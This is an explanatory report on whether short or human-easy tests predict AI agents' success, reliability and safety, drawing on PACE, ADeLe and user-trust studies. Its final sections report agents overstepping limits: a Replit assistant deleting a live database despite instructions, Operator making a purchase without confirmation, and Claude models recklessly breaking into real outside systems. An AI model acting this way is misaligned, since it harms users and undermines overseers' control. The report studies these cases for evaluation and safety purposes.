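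An AI system can fail badly at work without making a mistake that an ordinary person would recognise. Mondal and Bhardwaj describe a well-known case, the Epic Sepsis Model, which warned hospital staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It had done well in internal tests, but in use it missed 67% of sepsis cases while raising alerts for 18% of patients. The program calculated a risk score from medical records and didn't answer questions in words, so altered exam questions could not have exposed the problem. For language models in clinics, the link between performance on altered questions and harm remains untested.

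### "Nobody asks that at work"

Easy tests involve basic steps that also come up at work. A common objection is that the exact questions don't, such as how many mugs are steaming or whether to walk to a car wash. That is true, but agents doing work tasks have failed to read a sketch when drawing a floor plan, to compare a video's length with the request, and to remove an item the customer no longer wanted when updating an order.

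A better version of the objection is that elementary mistakes still happen but no longer matter much, because judgement and design now limit what the best models can do. The reports from Epoch and Mollick support this for now. But elementary mistakes may not keep becoming less important, because a mistake can ruin more value when the rest of the work is better.

Suppose that *m* is the chance that a job contains a serious elementary mistake, and *q* is the chance that everything else about the work is acceptable. If the two are independent, the share of failures that only an elementary mistake caused is:

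*qm*/[1 − *q*(1 − *m*)]

With *m* fixed at 5%, this gives:

| Chance that the rest of the work is acceptable (*q*) | Share of failures due only to an elementary mistake |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 4.8% |
| 90% | 31% |

An elementary mistake rarely changes the outcome when most of an agent's work is poor, because the client would have rejected the work anyway. As the rest of the work improves, the mistake is more likely to be the only reason for rejection. Whether elementary mistakes cause a growing share of failures therefore depends on how quickly they become rarer. If the share of jobs containing one (*m*) falls to 1% by the time the share that are otherwise acceptable (*q*) reaches 90%, elementary mistakes account for only 8% of failures.

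The remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch. A client may not think to measure a beautiful window design, whereas a childlike drawing would probably lead them to examine everything else in the project.

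## Can short tests be chosen so that they predict success on long tasks?

Short tests can roughly predict how well models do on long agent tasks if researchers choose the questions for that purpose. *PACE* (Song, Sutawika and colleagues, 2026) used models' results on 100 short questions to estimate the models' average scores on four agent benchmarks, with a typical error of about four percentage points. But the pool of questions contained no trick questions or altered puzzles, so nobody yet knows how well those would predict if chosen the same way.

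Humanity's First Exam looks for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. Such a question can be useless for forecasting. If all five models in a comparison miscount the same coffee mugs, they all get the same score, and the question can't help rank them. A dull question about the order of steps in a plan is more useful if the two best models get it right and the other three get it wrong.

### How PACE picks its questions

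Song and colleagues collected results for 14 recent models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on the four agent benchmarks and on 19 cheaper tests of skills such as planning, coding and following instructions. The cheaper tests provided a pool of more than 44,000 questions.

PACE sets one model aside and works with the other 13. For each short question, it calculates how strongly the models' results correlate with their ranking on the agent benchmark. It ignores the sign, so a question that better agents tend to get wrong counts as much as one they tend to get right.

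PACE fills part of the list of 100 with the questions that have the strongest correlations. It selects the rest using both correlation and how much each question contributes to the main patterns in the models' results across the whole pool. It then fits a formula to each part and combines the two predictions to estimate the agent score of the model it set aside. Song and colleagues repeated this with each of the 14 models set aside in turn.

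Setting a model aside matters because, in such a large pool, some questions will match the agent scores by luck. Suppose six of the 13 models pass a question for reasons unrelated to agent work. The chance that they are exactly the six best or the six worst agents is 2 in 1,716, or about one in 860. In a pool of 44,000 such questions, about 50 would separate the models perfectly by luck. One rival method fitted the scores of all 14 models to within about half a point on average, but missed by 5.7 points when predicting the score of a model left out of the fit.

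### How good the estimates are

| Agent benchmark | The agent's job | Average error (points) | Rank correlation | Main sources of the 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Finding answers with a browser and other tools | 5.8 | 0.79 | Planning (37), following instructions (26) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing bugs described in text | 2.1 | 0.67 | Images of web pages (34), visual puzzles (29) |
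| SWE-bench Multimodal | Fixing bugs whose reports include images | 2.2 | 0.89 | Planning (22), code from large projects (20) |
| SWT-Bench | Writing tests that expose a bug | 5.1 | 0.89 | Planning (56), images of web pages (34) |

PACE had an average error of 3.8 points and an average rank correlation of 0.81 across the four benchmarks. It also identified the better of two models 84% of the time.

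PACE's error of 3.8 points is less impressive if the models' scores were close together. At its strictest setting, one rival method had a rank correlation of zero, probably because it discarded every question and predicted scores near the average. Its error was 7.5 points, so PACE seems to remove about half the error of an uninformed guess.

The check was also easier than predicting the performance of a model from an unfamiliar developer. The 14 models include closely related ones, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, or GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.2 Codex. When PACE held out one of them, it could still learn from the other. The study of commonsense tests used a stricter check that held out whole families of models.

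Song and colleagues compared PACE with other ways of choosing questions and with running a sample of the agent tasks, but not with a general capability index. We therefore can't tell whether the 100 questions add anything to what such an index would predict. In the questions' favour, all 14 models are fairly recent, which makes a correlation of 0.81 harder to achieve than it would be with a mix of old and new models.

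Tests of only 25 questions worked almost as well, with an average error of 4.0 points. Running 100 short questions costs a few dollars at most, while running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified costs about $600.

### Are easy questions among the best predictors?

The visual puzzles and the questions about images of web pages are the closest items in the pool to perceptual probes, although Song and colleagues included them to cover visual skills, not because people find them easy. PACE selected some of both types for every agent benchmark. The two types made up 63 of the 100 questions it selected for SWE-bench Verified, where the agent works only with text.

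Song and colleagues explain that the visual questions separated the leading models sharply, while most of the models could already answer the coding questions. That would be encouraging for perceptual probes, since it suggests a test can predict an outcome it doesn't resemble.

Other explanations are less encouraging. Some of the 14 models, such as Qwen3 Coder, are built for text, so a question with an image may mainly distinguish them from all-round models, which could be better agents for other reasons. Some questions may also be on the list by chance. Song and colleagues warn that the weight PACE gives to any one question may be unreliable.

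A direct test would be to add SimpleBench, the altered puzzles and Humanity's First Exam to the pool. If PACE then chose many of their questions and its errors shrank, that would show that human-easy tasks have predictive value the other tests lack. But PACE can't use a question that every model fails. If all 14 models misread the same kind of gauge, that weakness wouldn't help to rank them, however much damage it did at work.

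### Rating what each task demands

ADeLe, a method from *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), avoids this problem by measuring each model separately. It describes models and tasks on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and the other two cover how long and how unusual a task is.

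GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale, from 0 for no demand to 5 or above. For example, a question might ask where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it without Sally seeing. That question might get a 4 for understanding other minds and a 0 for quantitative reasoning. GPT-4o's ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with ratings that five people agreed on.

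The model being assessed then answers the questions. Its ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it has a 50% chance of success, provided the question doesn't demand more on any other scale.

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with a model whose levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task that demands levels 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model meets every demand except the second, so ADeLe predicts that it will fail and identifies the second ability as the reason.

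Suppose each extra level of demand divides the odds of success by four. The odds are even at level 2, where the demand equals the model's ability. At level 4 they are 1 to 16, or a 6% chance of success. Simplifying the task so that it demands only level 1 of the second ability would raise the odds to 4 to 1, or an 80% chance.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each model to estimate that model's chance of success from a question's ratings. They scored the programs by AUROC, the probability that a program gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages for 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The alternative is a language model trained to predict success from the question's text.

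| Questions to predict | ADeLe | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings gave no advantage on familiar tasks, but they did on unfamiliar ones. Predictions of GPT-4o's success had an AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks and 0.83 on unfamiliar benchmarks. For o1, the most accurate model in the study, the AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks was only 0.71. Other models that reason at length before answering were also harder to predict there, which matters because leading models now usually work that way. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a web article about the method, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but this seems to be the AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, which is not the share of predictions that were correct.

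#### Would ADeLe foresee an easy failure?

Failures on human-easy tasks are a problem for ADeLe because it predicts that models will succeed when demands are low. If GPT-4o rated the car wash question at level 1 on every scale, a model with an ability of 4 on all of them would have 64 to 1 odds of success in the invented example. Yet 33 of 53 models never chose the correct answer, to drive, in ten attempts.

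ADeLe's scale for unusual tasks might help predict failures on human-easy tasks, since it rates how unlikely a question is to have appeared in books, tests or online. But an altered puzzle looks much like a famous one, so it might get a low rating for the same reason that models get it wrong. None of the 20 benchmarks consists of trick questions or altered puzzles, and all are text only, so the published accuracy doesn't show how well ADeLe would predict results on human-easy tasks.

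The length scale is more promising for predicting long tasks. Zhou and colleagues use the example of ten simple additions that count as correct only if every answer is right. This is harder than one addition because there are more chances to make a mistake, although the arithmetic is no more advanced. The ADeLe Team reports that length was a very good predictor and compares it to METR's measure of task length. However, few of the 20 benchmarks resemble an agent's work.

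### Predicting single coding tasks

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predict whether an agent will complete a particular programming task. They rely on agents' past results on other long tasks instead of short tests. Their formula for the chance of success is:

1/(1 + *e*^−(*m* + *s* − *d*))

Here *m* is the model's ability, *s* is the contribution of its scaffold (the tools and instructions around the model), and *d* is the task's difficulty. If *m* is 1, *s* is 0.5 and *d* is 2, the chance of success is 38%. A better scaffold with an *s* of 1.5 would raise it to 62%, which is another reason to test a complete product and not just the model.

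Ge and colleagues estimated the difficulty of new tasks by using language models to analyse each task's description, surrounding code, tests and correct solution. Their predictions of whether an agent would solve a new task from SWE-bench Verified had an AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for a method that used only each agent's average success rate. On two benchmarks they left out of the fitting, the best AUROCs were 0.70 and 0.74.

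Nobody has the correct solution when assigning real work. In a separate comparison on SWE-bench Verified, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.79 when the language model saw only the problem description. The method also can't make predictions for a model or scaffold that has no past results.

Ge and colleagues also tried to shorten the long test itself. Their program chose each task so that the agent had a roughly even chance of success, because we learn little from a result that was nearly certain. This gave better estimates of the agent's ability than choosing at random, but only for about the first 40 tasks. Ge and colleagues put the cost of all 500 tasks at $350 to $500, so 40 would cost roughly $28 to $40. A company comparing a few agents could probably afford to test them on a sample of its own jobs, and would then have less need for a short test as a substitute.

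### From one question to a long conversation

A short test can also miss weaknesses that appear only as a task goes on. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups tasks by which models fail them. It applies this method to both single questions and longer conversations, but in separate analyses with different tasks, so it doesn't show whether a model's weakness on single questions recurs in conversation.

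The conversation study tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 363 tasks at seven levels of depth. In the largest of the six groups, all five models failed nearly all of the 162 tasks, most of which were at the greatest depth. Saban counts this group as one of three with no counterpart among single questions.

This fits the finding that web agents do much worse when the same task comes after a long history. But the 162 tasks (45% of the total) don't give a failure rate for long conversations, because Saban built the collection by searching for the depth at which models start to fail. The other two groups have only 10 and 11 tasks.

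Short tests show some promise when the tasks are single questions. Saban used 50 questions, chosen to cover every group of failures, to rank a new model's weaknesses from worst to mildest. This ranking agreed much better with the full results than one based on 50 random questions did (0.81 against 0.34 on Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement).

However, the four leading models he used to find hard questions all failed the same 356 of 500 questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Older models routinely score above 85% on MMLU, so the scoring was probably faulty, and some of the groups may reflect that fault rather than real weaknesses.

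### Predicting benchmarks instead of deployments

All these methods predict results on other tests rather than success in real-world use. Three of PACE's four agent benchmarks concern software, and all four used the same agent program. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) presents ADeLe as a way to predict performance on any task, but its evidence comes from benchmark questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the supplement to the *Nature* version of their paper that real problems may differ in difficulty from a benchmark's questions on the same subject.

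PACE also predicts average scores rather than reliability. These limits come more from the data than from the approach. With the right data, PACE could select questions that predict error rates in real jobs or consistency across repeated runs. That would require results from a dozen or more models doing the same work, and people to check the output. Few companies have that, although a service that sends customers' requests to many models might be able to collect it. ADeLe requires only one model's results, so a company could rate its own past jobs and check whether its predictions match what happened.

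### When the prediction stops working

A formula that predicts real errors could still fail once developers know which questions it uses. Suppose a model's agent score is usually 20 points plus half its short-test score, so a model that scores 60 on the short test should score 50 as an agent. If its developer trains it on the short questions and raises that score to 90, the formula predicts an agent score of 65. If the model has not improved at agent work, the prediction is 15 points too high, about four times PACE's average error.

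Song and colleagues suggest keeping the questions private, replacing them regularly or drawing a new sample for each test. They also recommend refitting the formula as new models appear, because secrecy wouldn't help with models that differ greatly from those used to fit it. Saban cites evidence that such predictions get worse for much stronger models, and doesn't claim that his groups would carry over to them.

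The published checks on PACE don't measure this risk well. In those checks, the formula that predicts an older model's score can be fitted to results from newer models, but a buyer has to predict a new model's score from the results of older ones. A more realistic check would fit the formula only to models released before a certain date and then predict the scores of those released later.

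## What do easy failures mean for the people who rely on AI, and for safety?

Easy failures can matter even if they don't predict a model's average error rate, because people judge what a model can do from what they have seen it do. After watching a model solve hard problems, people may trust it with simpler ones that it gets wrong. Others may give up a useful tool after seeing a silly answer. Safety depends more on rare errors that nobody catches in time than on the average error rate. Some of those errors will be elementary, but the worst harm may come from poor judgement or wrong goals, which easy questions hardly test.

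### What people infer from a mistake

A person's mistake on an easy task is a warning sign. Suppose that half of the applicants for a job are strong and half are weak. Strong applicants fail an easy question 1% of the time and a hard one 40% of the time, while weak applicants fail them 20% and 80% of the time. An applicant who fails the easy question then has a 95% chance of being weak (20/21), compared with 67% (80/120) for one who fails the hard question. If a model's errors were unrelated to what people find hard, its failure on an easy question would be no worse a sign than its failure on a hard one.

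*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people judge AI by how hard tasks are for humans, even when this misleads them. On 414 school maths problems, ChatGPT 3.5, an early chatbot, beat the average person (82% correct against 67%), but its success was unrelated to how hard people found each problem. Participants still expected it to do worse on problems that people found harder, and they lost more confidence in it after it failed an easier one.

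In another experiment, 117 participants repeatedly chose between a person and an AI system for two sets of problems. People got 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set right, while the AI got 66% of each, so the best policy was to use the AI only for the hard set. The share of participants who ended up using the AI for everything was 34% when it had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot, and 15% when it appeared as a nameless black box. These participants trusted the AI too much, probably because they saw it succeed on hard problems and assumed it must also be better at easy ones.

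Silly mistakes can also drive users away from a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real answers from a parenting chatbot, most of whose answers were highly useful. The answers the parents saw were all about equally useless, but some were closer than others to what the user had asked. Of the parents who saw the closer answers, 49% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 39% of those who saw the less relevant ones.

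#### When a better model leads to worse results

*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) explains how misplaced trust can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and advanced calculus but fails at basic calculus. A user who sees the second model solve an advanced problem may give it all three kinds of work. If there is an equal amount of each, a third of its answers will be wrong. The user of the first model gives it only arithmetic and sees no errors.

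In a study of how people generalise, participants gave 18,972 responses about questions from 79 tasks. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to produce one. Based on a program fitted to the responses, the chance of a revision was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. In one example, a correct answer to a basic question about colour would hardly affect expectations about a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer probably would.

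The researchers then used this program in place of people to compare eight models, all from 2023 or earlier. GPT-4's results matched expectations best for users who would rely on any answer they thought more likely right than wrong, but worst for users who demanded 99% confidence. The last-place result is weak evidence that better models create false confidence, because the eight scores ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392 on a sample of 500 pairs of questions.

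A newer experiment found less sensitivity to easy mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. The tool failed one, three or five times, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones, a difference that chance could explain.

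Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept an odd pattern of errors if they can see it clearly. A calculator is nothing like a person, but everyone knows what it can do. In the experiment, all the errors were at one end of the difficulty range and participants saw a summary of the results, which a chatbot's users don't get. The bids also don't show conclusively what people believed, since expectations of AI's usefulness did fall more after errors on simple diagrams.

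### Is human difficulty still a guide to errors?

*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) found that 32 GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM models released up to 2023 made more mistakes on questions that people considered harder, but also made mistakes on very easy ones. Users therefore could not rely on a simple rule such as trusting a model with anything easy, which would have helped them avoid many mistakes. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The main exception was its almost perfect results on easy science questions.

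The more developed models were also less likely to decline to answer, and gave plausible wrong answers instead. When Zhou and colleagues asked people to check answers, the checkers often accepted wrong ones, even on easy questions. The checkers did well mainly on easy additions and on anagrams, where anyone can verify the answer quickly.

The study left out models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as most leading models now do. *KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) tested such models on 339 maths problems from South Korea's college entrance exam and compared their errors with those of hundreds of thousands of students. With extended reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.4% of the problems, and the leading models made fewer errors than students at every level of difficulty.

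However, on 2% to 5% of the easier problems, each of three open models usually answered correctly without extended reasoning and incorrectly with it. Compared with students, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained most from reasoning on the hardest problems, while Claude Sonnet 4 gained slightly more on the easiest. A user who knew only their overall scores could not have predicted this difference. Even the easiest group included problems that half of the students got wrong, so these results are only loosely relevant to human-easy tasks.

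In some kinds of reasoning, models and people have trouble with the same questions. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared them on 160 abductive reasoning problems, which involve working out the most plausible explanation. People were right 85% of the time on problems that at least three quarters of the models solved, but only 49% on those that at least three quarters failed.

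What people find hard seems to be a fair guide to models' errors in exam maths and some kinds of reasoning, but a poor one in spelling. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on finding words that fit certain rules about their letters. More than 80% of people found words such as "data" and "papa", but models missed them more than 92% of the time. To predict errors, a user needs to know the kind of task as well as how hard it looks.

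Models are not good at providing this guidance themselves. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models estimated how difficult students would find exam questions. GPT-5's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the real difficulty, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1, and advanced models tended to overestimate how well students would do. A company that used a model to decide which jobs were simple enough to skip human review would be relying on poor estimates of difficulty.

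### Can users spot a confident mistake?

A user who doesn't know where a model fails might still notice something odd about a wrong answer. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, looked for such signs in the language model that Apple lets developers build into apps. The model runs on the user's device and has about 3 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models, so its error rates don't carry over to them.

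The model almost always expressed about 99% confidence, whether it was right or wrong. In a set of 3,019 short answers given with at least 80% confidence, 2,161 were wrong. The researchers trained a program to tell the right answers from the wrong ones using 15 features that a user could see, such as length, readability and cautious wording. Its AUROC was 0.55, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For three other small models, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.64.

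Pandey and colleagues did not test any users. Someone who knows the subject may recognise a wrong answer from its content, which the 15 features did not cover. People who don't know the subject have the most reason to ask, and the audit shows that the style of an answer gives them almost no help in recognising a wrong one.

They also compared signals that an app could check automatically. The table gives each signal's AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

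| Signal | Trivia | School maths |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Balance of hedging and checking in its reasoning | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Length of the answer | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Agreement among five answers to the same question | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Only agreement among the five attempts worked reasonably well on both kinds of question. When an app withheld trivia answers on which the attempts disagreed, confident errors fell from 57% of questions to 5%, and accuracy on the questions it still answered rose from 43% to 83%. But it answered only 28% of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 43% to about 23% (0.28 × 0.83).

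After the check, 17% of the remaining answers were still wrong. The check would miss mistakes that a model repeats every time, which are common on easy questions.

### Rare errors at scale

An error rate that is negligible for one person can be a daily problem for a company. If agents built on one model carry out a million actions a day and one in 10,000 is wrong, they make 100 errors a day. If one error in 100 does serious harm, the company has one serious incident a day on average. A person who asks for 20 actions a day would see an error of any kind only about once every 500 days, which is too rarely to learn where the model goes wrong.

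Even a perfect score on Humanity's First Exam would only suggest a failure rate below about one in 1,000, which isn't enough to show that a model is safe to run at this scale.

Other industries set much stricter targets. US aviation, for example, aims for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, according to Rabanser and colleagues. If the company applied the same rate to each agent action, it would expect one catastrophe about every 1,000 days. The comparison is rough, because an action isn't equivalent to a flight hour and most wrong actions aren't catastrophic.

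#### Why copies may fail together

Unlike a million different people, a million copies of one model have the same parameters and often the same instructions, so an input that misleads one will probably mislead the others. Random word choice may vary their answers, but it doesn't remove a shared weakness. The model in Apple's devices varies even less when it fills in a fixed format, giving nearly the same output each time.

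An average of 100 errors a day can therefore come from independent errors or from a single shared cause. If the errors are independent, the company will see between about 80 and 120 on most days. A shared cause might be a supplier's new invoice layout that makes every copy of the AI read the wrong total. If this happens on one day in 100 and affects 1% of that day's actions, there are 10,000 errors on that day and none on the other 99, and the company may have to correct all those payments at once.

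Using models from different developers might help, but perhaps not much. Wu and colleagues compared which impossible requests 12 models failed, and found that the weaker models failed largely the same ones, while Claude Opus 4.7 was least like the rest. This is weaker evidence of shared blind spots than it seems. The researchers measured overlap as the number of requests both models failed, divided by the number at least one failed. Two models that each fail 90% of requests independently and at random would have an overlap of 82% (0.81/0.99), and a model that fails fewer requests would tend to overlap less.

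The studies of word puzzles and exam questions provide better evidence, because models agreed more with one another than with people about what was difficult. None of these studies compared copies of a single model in deployment, so the size of the risk is unknown.

### Reviewed assistants and unattended agents

The same failure on an easy task can be harmless in an assistant but cause harm in an agent. If a chatbot tells someone to walk to the car wash, they will realize before leaving home that they need to take the car. Mistakes on human-easy tasks are, by definition, ones that most people could avoid, so a human reviewer is well placed to catch them, but only if the reviewer looks at the original material. A wrong count of damaged boxes in a report looks normal to someone who hasn't seen the photograph.

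Reviewing every AI action is rarely practical at scale. Checking a million actions a day, at ten seconds each, would take nearly 350 people working eight-hour shifts. If only 2% of the actions are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions, seven people could check those.

Shared failures do more damage at once than independent errors, but they are also easier to detect by checking a random sample of actions. On the day of the new invoice layout, when 1% of actions are wrong, a reviewer who checks 300 actions has a 95% chance of finding at least one error. This takes 50 minutes, and an early check could stop most of the damage. If the errors are independent and affect one action in 10,000, the same check has only a 3% chance of finding one.

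An unattended agent has no such reviewer, and it can act on its mistake. Rabanser and colleagues mention two such incidents. An AI assistant from Replit, a coding company, deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. These cases show that agents can act without approval, but not how often they do or whether the same models would have failed an easy test.

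Averages are a poor way to compare such risks. Rabanser and colleagues score safety by multiplying the chance that an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of the harm, then subtracting the result from 1. An agent that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) on 4% of tasks and one that does the most serious kind of harm (severity 1) on 1% of tasks both score 0.99, though few companies would regard them as equally safe.

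### Harm that easy questions do not test

The main objection to using easy tests for safety is that serious harm may have little to do with elementary mistakes. A model could answer every easy question correctly and still take a reckless shortcut or pursue a goal its users would reject. In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, which is closer to poor judgement than to failure on an easy question.

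Some easy questions come close to testing judgement, because they show whether a model stops when it notices that something is wrong. In Wu and colleagues' test, GLM-5.1 went along with about 56% of the requests it had recognised as impossible, compared with about 17% for Claude Opus 4.7. But a plan to fuel an electric car at a petrol station harms nobody, and a model might behave differently when stopping would mean abandoning a long, nearly finished task.

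*The Hot Mess of AI*, a 2026 conference paper, suggests that serious harm may be more closely tied to unreliability than this objection implies. It found that models behaved less coherently the longer they reasoned and acted, and that larger models were sometimes less coherent than smaller ones. It predicts that future AI systems will cause something like "industrial accidents" through unpredictable behaviour more often than they will cause harm by steadily pursuing a wrong goal. If so, measures of consistency are relevant to safety. But the incoherence grew over long stretches of work, so it has little chance to appear in a single reply to a short question.

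A model that steadily pursued a wrong goal would be the hardest to detect with easy tests, because it could answer every question correctly and consistently. One safety test also can't replace another, since the results of safety benchmarks with the same label often agree only weakly. Before a company lets an agent act unattended, it needs to test the agent with the same access and reasons to do harm that the agent would have at work.
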